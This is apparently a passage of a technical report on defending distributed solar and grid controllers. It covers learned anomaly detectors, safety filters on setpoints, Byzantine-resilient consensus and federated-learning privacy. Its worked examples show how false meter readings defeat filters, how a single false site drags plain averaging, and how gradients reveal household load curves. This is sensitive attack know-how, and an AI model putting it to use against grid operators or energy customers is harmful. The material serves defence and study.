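The field-station monitors described earlier use power-flow calculations to check whether readings are consistent. A learned detector can also find unusual patterns that break no physical law. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed one that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, the network reconstructs unfamiliar data less accurately than normal data, so a large error suggests a fault or an attack.

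The detector combines frequency, voltage and current readings, which arrive 60 times a second, with less regular network traffic data. It runs on an inexpensive single-board computer or on security equipment that a utility already owns. Research & Development World reports a field test at a solar site of New Mexico's largest utility. The sites keep control of their data because operators can exchange alerts without revealing proprietary information, according to T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues*. An attacker can still evade the detector by keeping false readings close to the patterns it learned.

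An alert is also much less useful if it doesn't show where the attack is. Suppose sites A to E share voltage readings and a detector finds that something is wrong. Unless it identifies the false reading, every controller must either keep using all five or ignore them all. Chen and colleagues' method does not identify the false reading, nor do Sandia's earlier neural networks, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*.

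Sandia's newer system uses a language model to help locate attacks. The system describes the equipment, connections and measurements as text, which the language model turns into data for a conventional classifier. The team tested it on a simulated 123-bus network with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles. Sandia reports 95% accuracy after a few hours of training, compared with 85% for an earlier version that required two months of manual data preparation.

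That accuracy is still low for continuous monitoring. If the system assessed the network once a minute and 5% of its results on normal data were wrong, it would raise 72 false alarms a day. The language model can also invent data, which could create a false threat or hide a real one. The team is working on ways to measure this before testing the system with a utility.

### Limits on what the controller can do

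Because detectors miss some attacks, a controller also needs limits that hold when its model is wrong. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that grid operators may be unable to check every manufacturer's controller, and that manufacturers may refuse to share how theirs work. A limit on the final setpoint helps operators here too, because it applies equally to a misled neural network, a badly trained one and a language-model agent.

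Clipping is the simplest such limit. If a controller at site C commands 130 kW, the inverter delivers its rated 100 kW. False voltage readings don't affect this limit because clipping doesn't use them. It works only if it happens after the controller's decision, in software that neither the controller nor a remote account can change. Like the rating check on incoming setpoints, clipping protects only the inverter.

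Projection onto a safe set also protects the feeder. The safe set contains every action that a model of the feeder predicts will keep the voltage within limits. If the controller proposes an action outside it, the filter substitutes the closest action inside. For a proposed output p, the filter finds the output u that solves

minimise (u − p)², subject to V + R(u − u₀) ≤ 1.05

where V is the measured voltage, u₀ is the present output and R is the voltage rise per kilowatt. A full version would also include the lower voltage limit and the inverter's rating.

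Suppose site C produces 60 kW, the voltage is 1.048 pu and R is 0.00008 pu per kW. The controller proposes 100 kW. The voltage can rise only another 0.002 pu before reaching its limit, which is enough for another 25 kW, so the filter allows 85 kW.

The calculation assumes that the reading and R are correct and that the other sites keep their output steady. If an attacker lowers the reading by 0.02 pu, the filter predicts 1.031 pu and allows the full 100 kW. The true voltage then rises to 1.051 pu, or to 1.064 pu if the same thing happens at all five sites.

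A safety margin can protect against errors up to a chosen size. To allow for readings that are 0.02 pu too low, the filter would use a limit of 1.03 pu instead of 1.05. But with an accurate reading of 1.048 pu, it would shut site C down completely, even though nothing was wrong.

### Slowing down before a limit

A control barrier function takes account of how quickly the grid is approaching a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the grid is safe and zero at the limit, then require

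dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As h gets smaller, the grid may approach the limit only more slowly, and at the limit it may not move any further. If the grid starts in a safe state and the controller can always meet this condition, it stays safe.

*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter designed to keep grid frequency within limits. The ideal filter needs information from the whole system, so each inverter instead runs an approximation that uses only its own estimates of frequency and its rate of change. The filter adds a correction to the inverter's normal response when frequency approaches a limit.

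In a detailed simulation of a 39-bus transmission system, demand suddenly rose by 525 MW across three buses. The frequency limits were 0.07 Hz either side of 60 Hz. Without the filters, frequency fell below the lower limit of 59.93 Hz at several inverters, but with them it stayed above that limit at all of them.

The guarantee weakens in three ways:

- **Power:** An inverter needs spare power to support the frequency. When the team limited the inverters' power, two reached their limits and the frequency at one of them fell below 59.93 Hz.
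- **Speed:** The filter takes time to respond. There were no violations with a time constant of up to about 12 milliseconds, but they appeared and grew with slower filters.
- **Measurement:** Errors in the frequency estimates add to the possible violation, and a faster filter does not remove this part.

Suppose α is 1 per second and the true frequency is 59.95 Hz. The filter should then let frequency fall by no more than 0.02 Hz per second. If an attacker adds a constant 0.05 Hz to the reading, the filter allows a fall of 0.07 Hz per second. It stops the fall only when the reading reaches 59.93 Hz, by which time the true frequency is 59.88 Hz.

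### A guarantee that allows for false measurements

Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026), in *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, include attacks in their safety proof. The inverters adjust reactive power according to a fixed curve, while an attacker alters both the voltage readings and the power the inverters deliver. The researchers look for a set of reactive power values that the controllers cannot leave under any attack within a stated bound, then check that every value in the set keeps customers' voltages and the inverters' output within their limits.

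They found such a guarantee for a model with five customers and a permitted range of 218.5 to 241.5 V. The attack could shift each reading by about 2 V, plus an amount that depended on the inverter's output. It could also halve each inverter's reactive power and add or subtract up to 70% of its capacity. In a 20-second simulation of one such attack, all voltages stayed within the permitted range.

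The proof assumes that the line properties are known, that customers' power stays within set bounds and that the voltage at the start of the feeder is within 5 V of nominal. It also depends on a shallow control curve. An inverter at the edge of the permitted voltage range uses only about a third of its reactive power capacity, so neither a false reading nor a real voltage problem can change its output much. A neural network would need a similar limit on how sharply its output can change, which would also make adversarial inputs less effective.

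The guarantee applies only while the measurement error stays within the bound, and an attacker who controls the meter can report any voltage. Site C could enforce a bound by comparing two independent meters and taking control away from the AI when they differ by more than 2 V.

### Switching to a simple controller

Taking control away from an AI controller requires a safe controller to replace it. In a Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the equipment while a monitor checks for problems. If the monitor finds one, it switches to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have already verified. The switch must happen early enough for the simpler controller to recover, since even a perfect controller cannot undo an overload that has already tripped a breaker.

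The simple controller that takes over from the AI must not depend on the same false reading. The standard curve that reduces solar output when voltage exceeds 1.05 pu is easy to verify, but if the true voltage is 1.06 pu and the meter reads 1.01 pu, the curve allows full output, so switching to it from the AI would not help.

The fixed limit of 75 kW per site, described earlier as a defence against false messages, needs no voltage reading either. It works even if every meter reading at the five sites is false, as long as each site obeys it, the voltage without solar power is at most 1.02 pu and the feeder's layout has not changed. An attacker could still defeat the limit by causing a voltage regulator at the substation to act on false readings. If the regulator raised the feeder's voltage by 0.01 pu, the voltage at the five sites would reach 1.06 pu.

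On a hot day when all five sites could safely run at 100 kW, switching to the fixed limit would lose 125 kW. An attacker could cause this loss by making one meter at each site give obviously wrong readings. For a few solar plants, the loss is acceptable if it keeps the voltage safe, but if thousands switched at once, the sudden drop in generation could disturb the whole grid's frequency. Sites should therefore reduce their output gradually where the voltage allows it, and wait for different lengths of time before returning to normal.

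## How can devices agree on an action when some of them send false values?

Even without contact with the control room, sites A to E could make fuller use of the feeder by agreeing on a shared setting than by each keeping to a fixed limit of 75 kW. With a shared setting, each site acts partly on its neighbours' messages, and an attacker may control one of those neighbours.

### Averaging with neighbours

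Suppose the DERMS is offline and the five sites have to settle on one share of full output for all of them. Each site starts with its own estimate. In average consensus, every site repeatedly moves its value towards its neighbours' values:

xᵢ(next) = xᵢ + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is site i's current value, the sum covers its neighbours j, and ε sets the step size. If messages travel both ways, every site follows the rule, and ε is small enough, all the sites end up at the average of their starting values without needing a central data store.

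With all five sites connected and ε = 1/5, each site takes the average of all five values. Sites A to D start at 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, but an attacker controls site E, which reports 0.90 in every round. After one round the honest sites are at 0.58. Each later round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so they approach 0.90. At that share the five sites would produce 450 kW and raise the voltage to 1.056 pu, above the limit of 1.05. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) points out that a single participant can pull the others to its own value by never changing it.

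### Discarding the most extreme values

The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm (W-MSR) adds a filter to the averaging. The owner first chooses f, the largest number of false neighbours that any site should tolerate. In each round, an honest site then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and ranks them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
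3. It does the same with the f lowest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With f = 1, site A discards 0.90 and averages the other four values to get 0.50. Sites B, C and D each discard 0.90 and 0.48, then average 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 to get 0.507.

| Round | Honest sites, plain averaging | Honest sites, W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
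| 1 | 0.580 | 0.500 to 0.507 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.505 to 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.507 |
| 20 | 0.895 | 0.507 |

Site E can still ignore the agreement and run at 100 kW, but with the others at 0.507 the voltage reaches only 1.044 pu.

The honest sites' values cannot leave the range they started in. If a false value above a site's own survives the filter, the site must have discarded f others at least as high. At most f − 1 of those can be false, so at least one honest site reported a value that high. The same argument applies to false values below the site's own. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used the proof assistant Coq to check W-MSR's correctness.

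An attacker can still influence the result by reporting values inside the range. If site E reports 0.52 in every round, the honest sites settle at 0.508. A site can also lie once about its starting value and then follow every rule. According to the survey, no algorithm can detect this because only the site knows the true value.

A more practical drawback of the filter is that the most extreme value may be the true one. In the feeder test by Ortmann and colleagues, W-MSR with f = 1 would have discarded the battery's growing signal for help. The filter suits quantities on which honest sites should roughly agree, not local voltages.

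### How many connections the filter needs

The filter keeps honest sites' values within their range on any network, but the sites agree only if enough information gets through. W-MSR guarantees agreement with up to f false neighbours per site if the network is (2f+1)-robust. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, define a network as r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of sites, at least one group contains a site with r or more neighbours outside that group.

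To tolerate one false site, the network must be 3-robust. It meets this condition if all five sites are connected to each other, because the smaller of any two groups then has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. Four sites are too few because they could be split into two pairs, leaving each site with only two neighbours outside its group. By the same count, tolerating two false sites takes nine fully connected sites.

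A network that fails the condition may still withstand an attack. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient when false sites send the same value to all their neighbours. Four fully connected sites meet this weaker condition for one false site. The stricter condition also covers Byzantine sites, which may send anything, including different values to different neighbours.

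A network can have many connections and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose two streets have five sites each, and every site is connected to all the others in its street and to one site across the road. One street starts at 0.40 and the other at 0.60. With f = 1, every site discards the only value that differs from its own, so the streets never agree, even though no site sends a false value. Zhang and colleagues use a network of this shape to show that robustness is a stricter requirement than connectivity. They also prove that checking a network's robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

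To tolerate one site that sends false values, a network must give each site at least three neighbours. If messages follow the power lines of a typical feeder, which branch like a tree, the site at the end of each branch has only one neighbour. The three devices in the test by Ortmann and colleagues could not have met the condition, because each had at most two neighbours. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) also warns that such conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that relaying messages through other sites reduces the number of direct connections the method needs.

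A shared mobile network could connect every site to every other, but since the attack on the Polish heat plant, CERT Polska has recommended blocking traffic between sites. Owners could block everything except the coordination messages, which would mean permitting ten links for sites A to E.

The choice of f is just as uncertain, because it assumes that compromising one site doesn't make the next easier to compromise. If A to E all keep the same factory password, as many of the Polish farms did, an attacker could take over all five, and no filter would help.

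### Agreeing on a price

Sites often need different settings, because one may have a full battery and another a cheap generator. A common method for such problems is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), in which each site solves its own problem and shares only a few quantities. Devangi, Bansal and Singhal (2026), in *An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks*, use it for energy trading between microgrids, small networks with their own generators and batteries. Slightly simplified, each round has three updates:

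1. Each site chooses the trade P that minimises J(P) + (ρ/2)(P − z + u)².
2. Its target becomes z = P − P̄.
3. The price signal becomes u + P̄.

J is the site's own cost, ρ is the weight on staying close to the target, and P̄ is the average of all planned trades, with sales positive and purchases negative. For example, if site A plans to sell 30 kW and site B plans to buy 10 kW, the average is 10 kW. The new targets balance, with A selling 20 kW and B buying 20 kW. The price signal rises by 10, which discourages selling more than buyers want.

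The sites keep their cost functions and meter readings, but their plans still reveal a lot. Suppose a site has demand D, solar output R and a generator that costs aG² + bG to produce G. If it has no battery and is not at a limit, its plan in each round is

P = (ρ(z − u) − θ) / (2a + ρ), where θ = 2a(D − R) + b

Someone who knows ρ and observes P, z and u in two rounds can solve for a and θ. If they also know the fuel cost b, they can calculate D − R, the site's demand minus its solar output. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimal Power Flow* (2019) confirms that standard distributed algorithms leak customers' loads in this way, and adds random noise to each round's results to counter this. In an example in *A Privacy-Preserving Distributed Control of Optimal Power Flow* (2021), an adversary who intercepted messages between control zones was highly likely to estimate the demand at one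 point in the network.

### False values in dispatch and trading

In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) filter price estimates rather than planned outputs, because honest power stations have good reasons to plan different outputs. Each station keeps its own estimate of a common price and adjusts it according to the gap between its output and the average demand. It then discards the highest and lowest estimates from its neighbours and averages the rest with its own.

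The team simulated six stations with one Byzantine participant, then a 118-bus system with 60 stations and two Byzantine participants. Filtering greatly reduced the gap between generation and demand. Without it, some false prices made the honest stations generate too little. Their costs then fell below those of the best possible schedule, so an operator who monitored only costs would have thought the system was doing well.

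Even with filtering, the errors kept adding up. Wang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in the worst case, because a station with unusual costs can look like one that sends false values. On a real grid, other reserves would have to cover the remaining gap between generation and demand.

Prediction offers another defence. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed P2P Energy Trading via Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies trading on a 15-bus network without a central market. Neighbours exchange voltages, currents and power flows as well as planned trades. An attacker altered the current and power values every fifth round while still satisfying the power-flow equations. The total trade should have settled at 300.88 kWh, but under attack it was still fluctuating around 201 kWh after 500 rounds.

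The team's defence has each site use the last 30 rounds and the physical relationships between the values to predict what its neighbours will send next. If a message differs too much from the prediction, the site uses the prediction instead, or the previous value if the prediction looks unreliable. With this defence, trading settled at 300.88 kWh after 312 rounds. The calculation took 119 seconds, compared with 33 seconds without an attack or a defence. That is acceptable for a market that clears every few minutes, but far too slow for frequency control.

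An attack can also leave the calculation looking normal. Devangi and colleagues simulated eight microgrids whose planned trades pass through a central market program. The attacker changed several planned trades at once so that the changes added up to zero, and kept each change within 5 kW of its value in the previous hour. The calculation still passed the market's test for completion, but the microgrids' costs rose by 31%.

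Their detector looks for unusual patterns in the trades and price signals. If it flags a possible attack, the market program raises ρ. If the detector's confidence is high, the program replaces the new plans with the last trusted ones. This reduced the extra cost from 31% to 7%. The detector missed 2.1% of attacks and raised false alarms in 1.0% of normal cases. Half of the test cases were attacks, but if only one market clearing in 1,000 were under attack, those rates would produce about ten false alarms for every real one.

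### Finding trustworthy equipment through a market

Anuradha Annaswamy's group at MIT, with several national laboratories and companies, developed a framework that scores equipment on its past behaviour (Nair, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Resilience of the Electric Grid through Trustable IoT-Coordinated Assets*). The framework runs a local electricity market at two levels. Every minute, owners of solar panels, batteries and flexible loads submit bids stating how much power they expect to use or supply and how far they could change that amount. Every five minutes, the operators who collect those bids trade with each other across the feeder, using a neighbour-to-neighbour method similar to ADMM.

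A separate program, the resilience manager, gives each participant a score:

RS = α·CS + (1 − α)·TS

The commitment score CS falls when a participant departs from the schedule it agreed to. The trustability score TS falls when the participant's power data or network traffic looks abnormal. The weight α is between 0 and 1. After an attack, the market recalculates everyone's schedule and relies more on participants with high scores.

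The team tested this on a 123-node feeder with many DERs. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Size | Outcome with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Extra load at ten nodes | 36 kW | Imports from the main grid fell by 123 kW |
| Loss of generation at four nodes | 650 kW | Imports were 1,328 kW, compared with 1,325 before the attack and 1,821 with no response |
| Feeder cut off from the main grid, with critical loads spread across it | 2,500 kW | Local sources supplied about 30% of the load |
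| Feeder cut off, with a military microgrid available | 2,500 kW | Local sources supplied about 80% of the load |

The response to the smallest attack was more than three times larger than the attack. In the 650 kW case, customers' load fell by 14% and costs rose by 32%, whereas importing more power would have raised costs by only 7%. The response is therefore worthwhile mainly when the main grid cannot supply the extra power. To model such a case, the team assumed that 552 feeders each lost 650 kW, or 359 MW in total. In a real-time simulation of the transmission system, the framework brought frequency back to 60 Hz.

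These results show that local equipment can replace lost power, but they provide less evidence about false messages. In every attack, generation disappeared or load rose, and no participant sent false values during the trading calculation. The framework also assumes that the scores travel over protected channels. An attacker who followed the market's rules for months would earn a high score, and the market would then rely on the attacker's equipment in an emergency.

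### With or without a central coordinator

A central coordinator is easier to audit because every site's message is in one log, so an investigator can repeat the calculation and find which value caused a bad setpoint. The coordinator can also compare all the plans at once, as Devangi and colleagues' detector does. But an attacker who takes over the coordinator can command every site, and coordination stops if the coordinator fails.

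Without a coordinator, no single computer has that power. But the evidence is scattered across the sites, and a Byzantine site may have sent each neighbour different values. If every site digitally signs its messages, two neighbours can compare copies and prove that a third sent them conflicting values. The owner also has to keep the filtering software correct at every site.

Many of these designs are only partly decentralised. Devangi and colleagues rely on a central market program, and the MIT framework relies on operators and resilience managers at each level. Sites A to E could sensibly use the DERMS in normal conditions and W-MSR when the DERMS is unreachable. Each gateway should still check the agreed share against its own limits, because W-MSR guarantees only that the result lies within the honest sites' starting range. If a shared fault makes all the honest sites' meters read low,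 they might all start at 0.90, and the filter would not discard any of those values.

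## Does federated learning keep grid telemetry private?

Training an AI model can take months of telemetry, and a single owner may not have enough. Federated learning lets several owners train one model without pooling their telemetry. Each site sends an updated copy of the model to an aggregator server, which combines the copies. But each site calculates its update from its telemetry, so someone who receives the update may be able to reconstruct the readings.

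### One round of federated averaging

Suppose sites A to E want to forecast their solar output. A real model has thousands of weights (adjustable numbers), but this one has a single weight, w. It predicts that a site will produce w times its rated power in full sun, and proportionally less in weaker light. In federated averaging, the most common method, each round has four steps:

1. The server sends every site the current model, here w = 0.70.
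2. Each site trains the model on its own readings. It calculates the gradient g, which is how quickly the prediction error grows as w increases, and changes w to w − αg, where α is a small step size. It repeats this many times.
3. Each site uploads its new value of w.
4. The server averages the uploads, giving more influence to sites with more readings:

w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of readings at site k, and n is the total for all sites.

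| Site | Readings | Share of the average | w after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 40% | 0.80 |
| B | 2,000 | 20% | 0.78 |
| C | 2,000 | 20% | 0.84 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| E | 1,000 | 10% | 0.50 |

The new shared value is 0.784, and the next round starts from there. In a test on electric vehicle charging, *SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 rounds, and each participant went through its own data 15 times per round. In a simpler variant, each site takes a single step and uploads the gradient itself. This needs more rounds and makes the readings easier to recover.

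Small devices can do federated learning. *Exploring Lightweight Federated Learning for Distributed Load Forecasting* (2024) found that training and running a small forecasting network on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist computer, used only 50 milliwatt-hours of extra energy.

### Participants with different measurements

Averaging makes sense only if w means the same thing at every site. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) calls this arrangement horizontal federated learning, in which every participant has the same kinds of data, such as the temperature, humidity and time of day in each home.

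In vertical federated learning, participants hold different measurements of the same event. When a cloud passes over the feeder, for example, site C records a drop in power, the substation records a change in voltage, and a weather company records the cloud. The participants first match their records by time. Each then runs its own part of the model and sends an intermediate result to a shared final part, which makes the prediction. The intermediate results are computed from raw readings, so they can also leak information.

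Researchers have applied the vertical approach to detecting false data and to controlling microgrids. Shahbaz and colleagues cite a version that kept a microgrid's voltage stable under attack in tests that included physical hardware.

### When the sites are too different

In the example, site E stands in the shade of a building and produces only 50 kW in full sun, but the shared model predicts 78.4 kW. In the next round, site E's update lowers w again while the other sites' updates raise it.

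If a model has only one weight, averaging the values from two sites gives a compromise between them. In a neural network, two sites can reach good solutions with very different weights, and the average may be worse than either. More local training between averages lets the sites' weights drift further apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* that large differences between participants can make training unstable and the final model less accurate.

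One remedy is clustering, which groups similar sites and trains a separate model for each group. Sites A to D would share a value of 0.816, and site E would keep 0.50. Forecasts would improve at sites C, D and E, stay about the same at site A and get slightly worse at site B, but site E would no longer benefit from the others' data. *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* (Rahman, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) describes a less drastic approach, in which smart meters train a model together and adapt it to their own data.

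Li and colleagues group similar records within each site instead. They also want to give less influence to sites whose models are far from the average, but their published formula gives those sites more, because it makes influence proportional to distance from the average. In the example, it would raise site E's share from 10% to 60%. The formula may be a misprint, so it needs checking before anyone implements the method.

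Other corrections can also make forecasts worse. Rashid and colleagues used data from five charging stations in Palo Alto, California, to test three corrections designed for dissimilar participants. The typical forecast error was 0.77 kWh with plain averaging and between 1.04 and 1.60 kWh with the corrections.

### A federated controller trained by a central one

Most of these models make forecasts, but Shahbaz and colleagues used the 39-bus New England model to test controllers that act directly on the grid. After each of the 20 training rounds, the server took a plain average of the ten generators' neural networks. Training took less than seven minutes in total.

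Even so, the training depended on central data, because the controller that the networks learned to copy used measurements from the whole system.

After two other test faults, the learned controllers again helped most at moderate shares of local control. The table shows how many seconds the locally controlled generators took to settle.

| Generators under local control | Fault 3, learned | Fault 3, fixed rule | Fault 5, learned | Fault 5, fixed rule |
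|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 71 | 76 | 460 |
| 30% | 85 | 78 | 38 | 71 |
| 50% | 118 | 191 | 75 | 105 |
| 60% | 125 | 272 | 79 | 69 |
| 70% | 400 | 383 | 380 | 77 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 511 | 400 | 60 |

The learned controllers were also slow to run. With half the generators under local control, simulating 300 seconds took 185 seconds with them and 2 seconds with the fixed rule. The team did not test networks trained alone, so the results don't show how much federated learning contributed.

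### How a gradient reveals a reading

A generator's frequency reveals little about anyone's private life, but a household's load curve can reveal which appliances people own and when they are home. Zhang, Rath and colleagues warn in *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (2024) that this could help a burglar choose a time and a target.

In the simplest case, an attacker can recover these readings with one division. Suppose a layer of a neural network calculates

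y = Wx + b

where x is the list of readings, W holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. The correct answer is t, and the error is L = (y − t)². For one training example, the gradients are

∂L/∂b = 2(y − t)

∂L/∂W = 2(y − t) · x

Dividing the second gradient by the first gives x. The server receives both gradients in a single-step update, so it can recover x unless the prediction was exactly right.

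For example, a home used 0.2 kW at night, 0.4 kW in the afternoon and 3.1 kW in the evening. The model predicted 1.2 kW for the next reading, but the true value was 0.9 kW. The bias gradient is 0.6 and the weight gradients are 0.12, 0.24 and 1.86. The server can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the home's three readings, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.1 kW. It can then put these readings into the model to get the prediction of 1.2 kW, and subtract half the bias gradient to recover the true value of 0.9 kW.

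Training usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives a mixture of their readings. Suppose a second day had readings of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 kW and a bias gradient of 0.2. The two days together give 0.40, 0.35 and 2.43 kW, which matches neither day but still shows the evening peak.

### Reconstructing load curves

Forecasting networks have several layers, so recovering the readings usually takes more than one division. Gradient inversion is a broader method that searches for readings whose gradient matches the real one. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to forecasting models. Its search favours load curves with a daily rhythm and a steady trend, and it uses similar data from elsewhere to estimate a likely range for each reading.

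The team tested the attack on three sets of electricity readings, taken every 15 or 30 minutes, and one set of air quality readings. For electricity, they tried to recover two days of data, the day the model received as input and the day it had to forecast. The error measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2, and a value of 0.1 means a typical error of about 10%.

When each update used one example, the attack recovered London smart meter readings almost perfectly from two simple types of network, with errors below 0.0001, but the error was 0.19 for a more complex network that randomly switches off some neurons during training. The next table shows how batch size affected the recovery of the input day from the complex network, before the team added the assumptions about rhythm, trend and range.

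| Examples in the batch | Error, public 15-minute dataset | Error, London smart meters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

In separate runs with batches of four, the added assumptions cut the error on the 15-minute dataset from 0.52 to 0.12. However, the team picked the settings whose results came closest to the true readings, which a real attacker could not do.

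The attack also requires the server to receive each site's update separately, after a single training step. The server must know the model and training settings and have data similar to the site's. A utility that runs the server could easily meet these conditions, because it chooses the training method and probably has old meter data.

Gated recurrent units, which keep a running summary of past readings, were the hardest to attack. When the whole network used them, the attack recovered only the general trend. But Rashid and colleagues also used these units, and a standard attack on their model still produced curves that correlated with the true data at 0.63 to 0.69. Changing the type of network is therefore not a reliable defence by itself.

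### A server that tampers with the model

So far we have assumed that the server follows the rules and only studies what it receives. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which each neuron responds to a different range of records. The server can compare the neurons' gradients to isolate each record in a batch, and then recover it by division.

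The attack also checks whether it has isolated a single record. This matters for numerical data because people cannot spot a badly reconstructed row of meter readings by eye, as they could a badly reconstructed photograph. On US census records, the attack recovered all 2,048 records in a batch within 11 rounds and confirmed them in the next. The tests did not include electricity data, but meter readings are a similar kind of record.

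A gateway can defend against this by inspecting each model before training on it. In the published attack, every neuron in the first layer has the same weights, which would be very unusual in an honest model. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend such checks in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* and consider attacks that alter the model easy to detect. That may be too optimistic, because Diana and colleagues can give the later layers realistic-looking weights, and an attacker who knows what a gateway checks for can try to disguise the rest.

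### Larger batches and more local training

Guo and colleagues also recommend larger batches and several local training steps before each upload. They show that, for attacks that search for matching data, the upper limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size. In their experiments on images, larger batches made these attacks less accurate.

Newer attacks have weakened this defence. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, using one round of single-step training and a server that did not alter the model. Keeping the batch size secret may not help either. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that an attacker who moderately overestimates the batch size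 generally does at least as well as one who knows it. Attackers can also combine information from several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

More local training is a better defence, but still a partial one. Diana and colleagues tested their attack on a participant with 1,024 records that trained in batches of 128. The attack recovered 560 records when the participant went through its data once per round. When the participant did so five times per round, the attack recovered 259 records, about a quarter of the total, and also produced about 27 false ones.

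Extra local training uses more of the device's computing time and energy. It also lets the models trained at dissimilar sites diverge further, so the setting that best protects site E's readings may make the shared model worse.

### Hiding each update in the total

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the sites can hide their individual updates. In secure aggregation, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the results.

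In an example with just sites A, B and C, each site multiplies its w by its share of the average. A and B share a mask of 700, A and C share −250, and B and C share 430.

| Site | Contribution | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.320 | + 700 − 250 | 450.320 |
| B | 0.156 | − 700 + 430 | −269.844 |
| C | 0.168 | + 250 − 430 | −179.832 |
| Total | 0.644 | 0 | 0.644 |

The server gets the correct total, but each upload is almost entirely random. A real model needs a separate mask for every weight, and the two sites generate these masks from a shared secret.

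Rashid and colleagues tested the masks on data from the Palo Alto charging stations and five electric vehicles. Masking reduced the correlation between the reconstructed curves and the true data from 0.63 to 0.04 for the stations and from 0.69 to 0.09 for the vehicles. The forecast error stayed at 0.689 kWh for the stations and fell from 2.36 to 2.28 kWh for the vehicles. Masks that cancel cannot improve a forecast, so this drop probably comes from chance variation in training. Each upload was 183 KB with or without masks.

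Each participant also sent the server an unmasked summary of the slow patterns in its load, which the server used to decide how much influence to give that participant. The team argues that this summary is harmless but did not test this with an attack.

In practice, masks cancel only if every site completes its upload. If site C loses its connection mid-round, its partners' masks remain in the total, and the server must recover the missing masks with help from the other sites. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) explains that the overhead of doing so grows with the square of the number of participants. Five sites have 10 pairs, and 1,000 sites have 499,500. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) describes versions with less overhead, in which each site shares masks with only some of the others.

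How well secure aggregation protects a site depends on the size of its group. If the server colludes with four of the five sites in a group, it can subtract their contributions from the total and recover the fifth site's. Clustering makes this worse because it splits sites into smaller groups, and when a group has only one site, the total is that site's own contribution.

Even without collusion, the total can leak data. If every site takes a single training step, the sum of their gradients is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch. An attack that can separate a batch of 128 records might therefore recover readings from the total. The attacker would not know which site each record came from, although a distinctive load curve might identify its owner. The masks also hide corrupted updates from the server, making poisoning harder to detect.

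### Checking whether a record was used

An attacker who already has a record may try to find out whether a model was trained on it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) calls this membership inference and warns that it works better when participants' data differ. Models often make smaller errors on their training records than on new ones, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training data.

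Someone with a copy of a factory's load curve could use it to find out whether the factory took part in a training scheme. That is less serious than recovering the curve itself, but the attack can work on the finished model, so masking the updates doesn't prevent it.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one participant can change the result. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the other defences lack. Each site first clips its update g so that its length is at most C, then adds random noise:

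g(clipped) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

g(sent) = g(clipped) + noise, with standard deviation σ

The parameter ε measures the remaining risk. Taking part can make any result at most e^ε times more likely, apart from a small failure probability δ. That factor is about 1.6 at an ε of 0.5, 2.7 at 1, and almost 3,000 at 8. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites US guidance that counts an ε of 1 or less as strong protection.

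For one round and an ε below 1, a standard formula for the noise is

σ = C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

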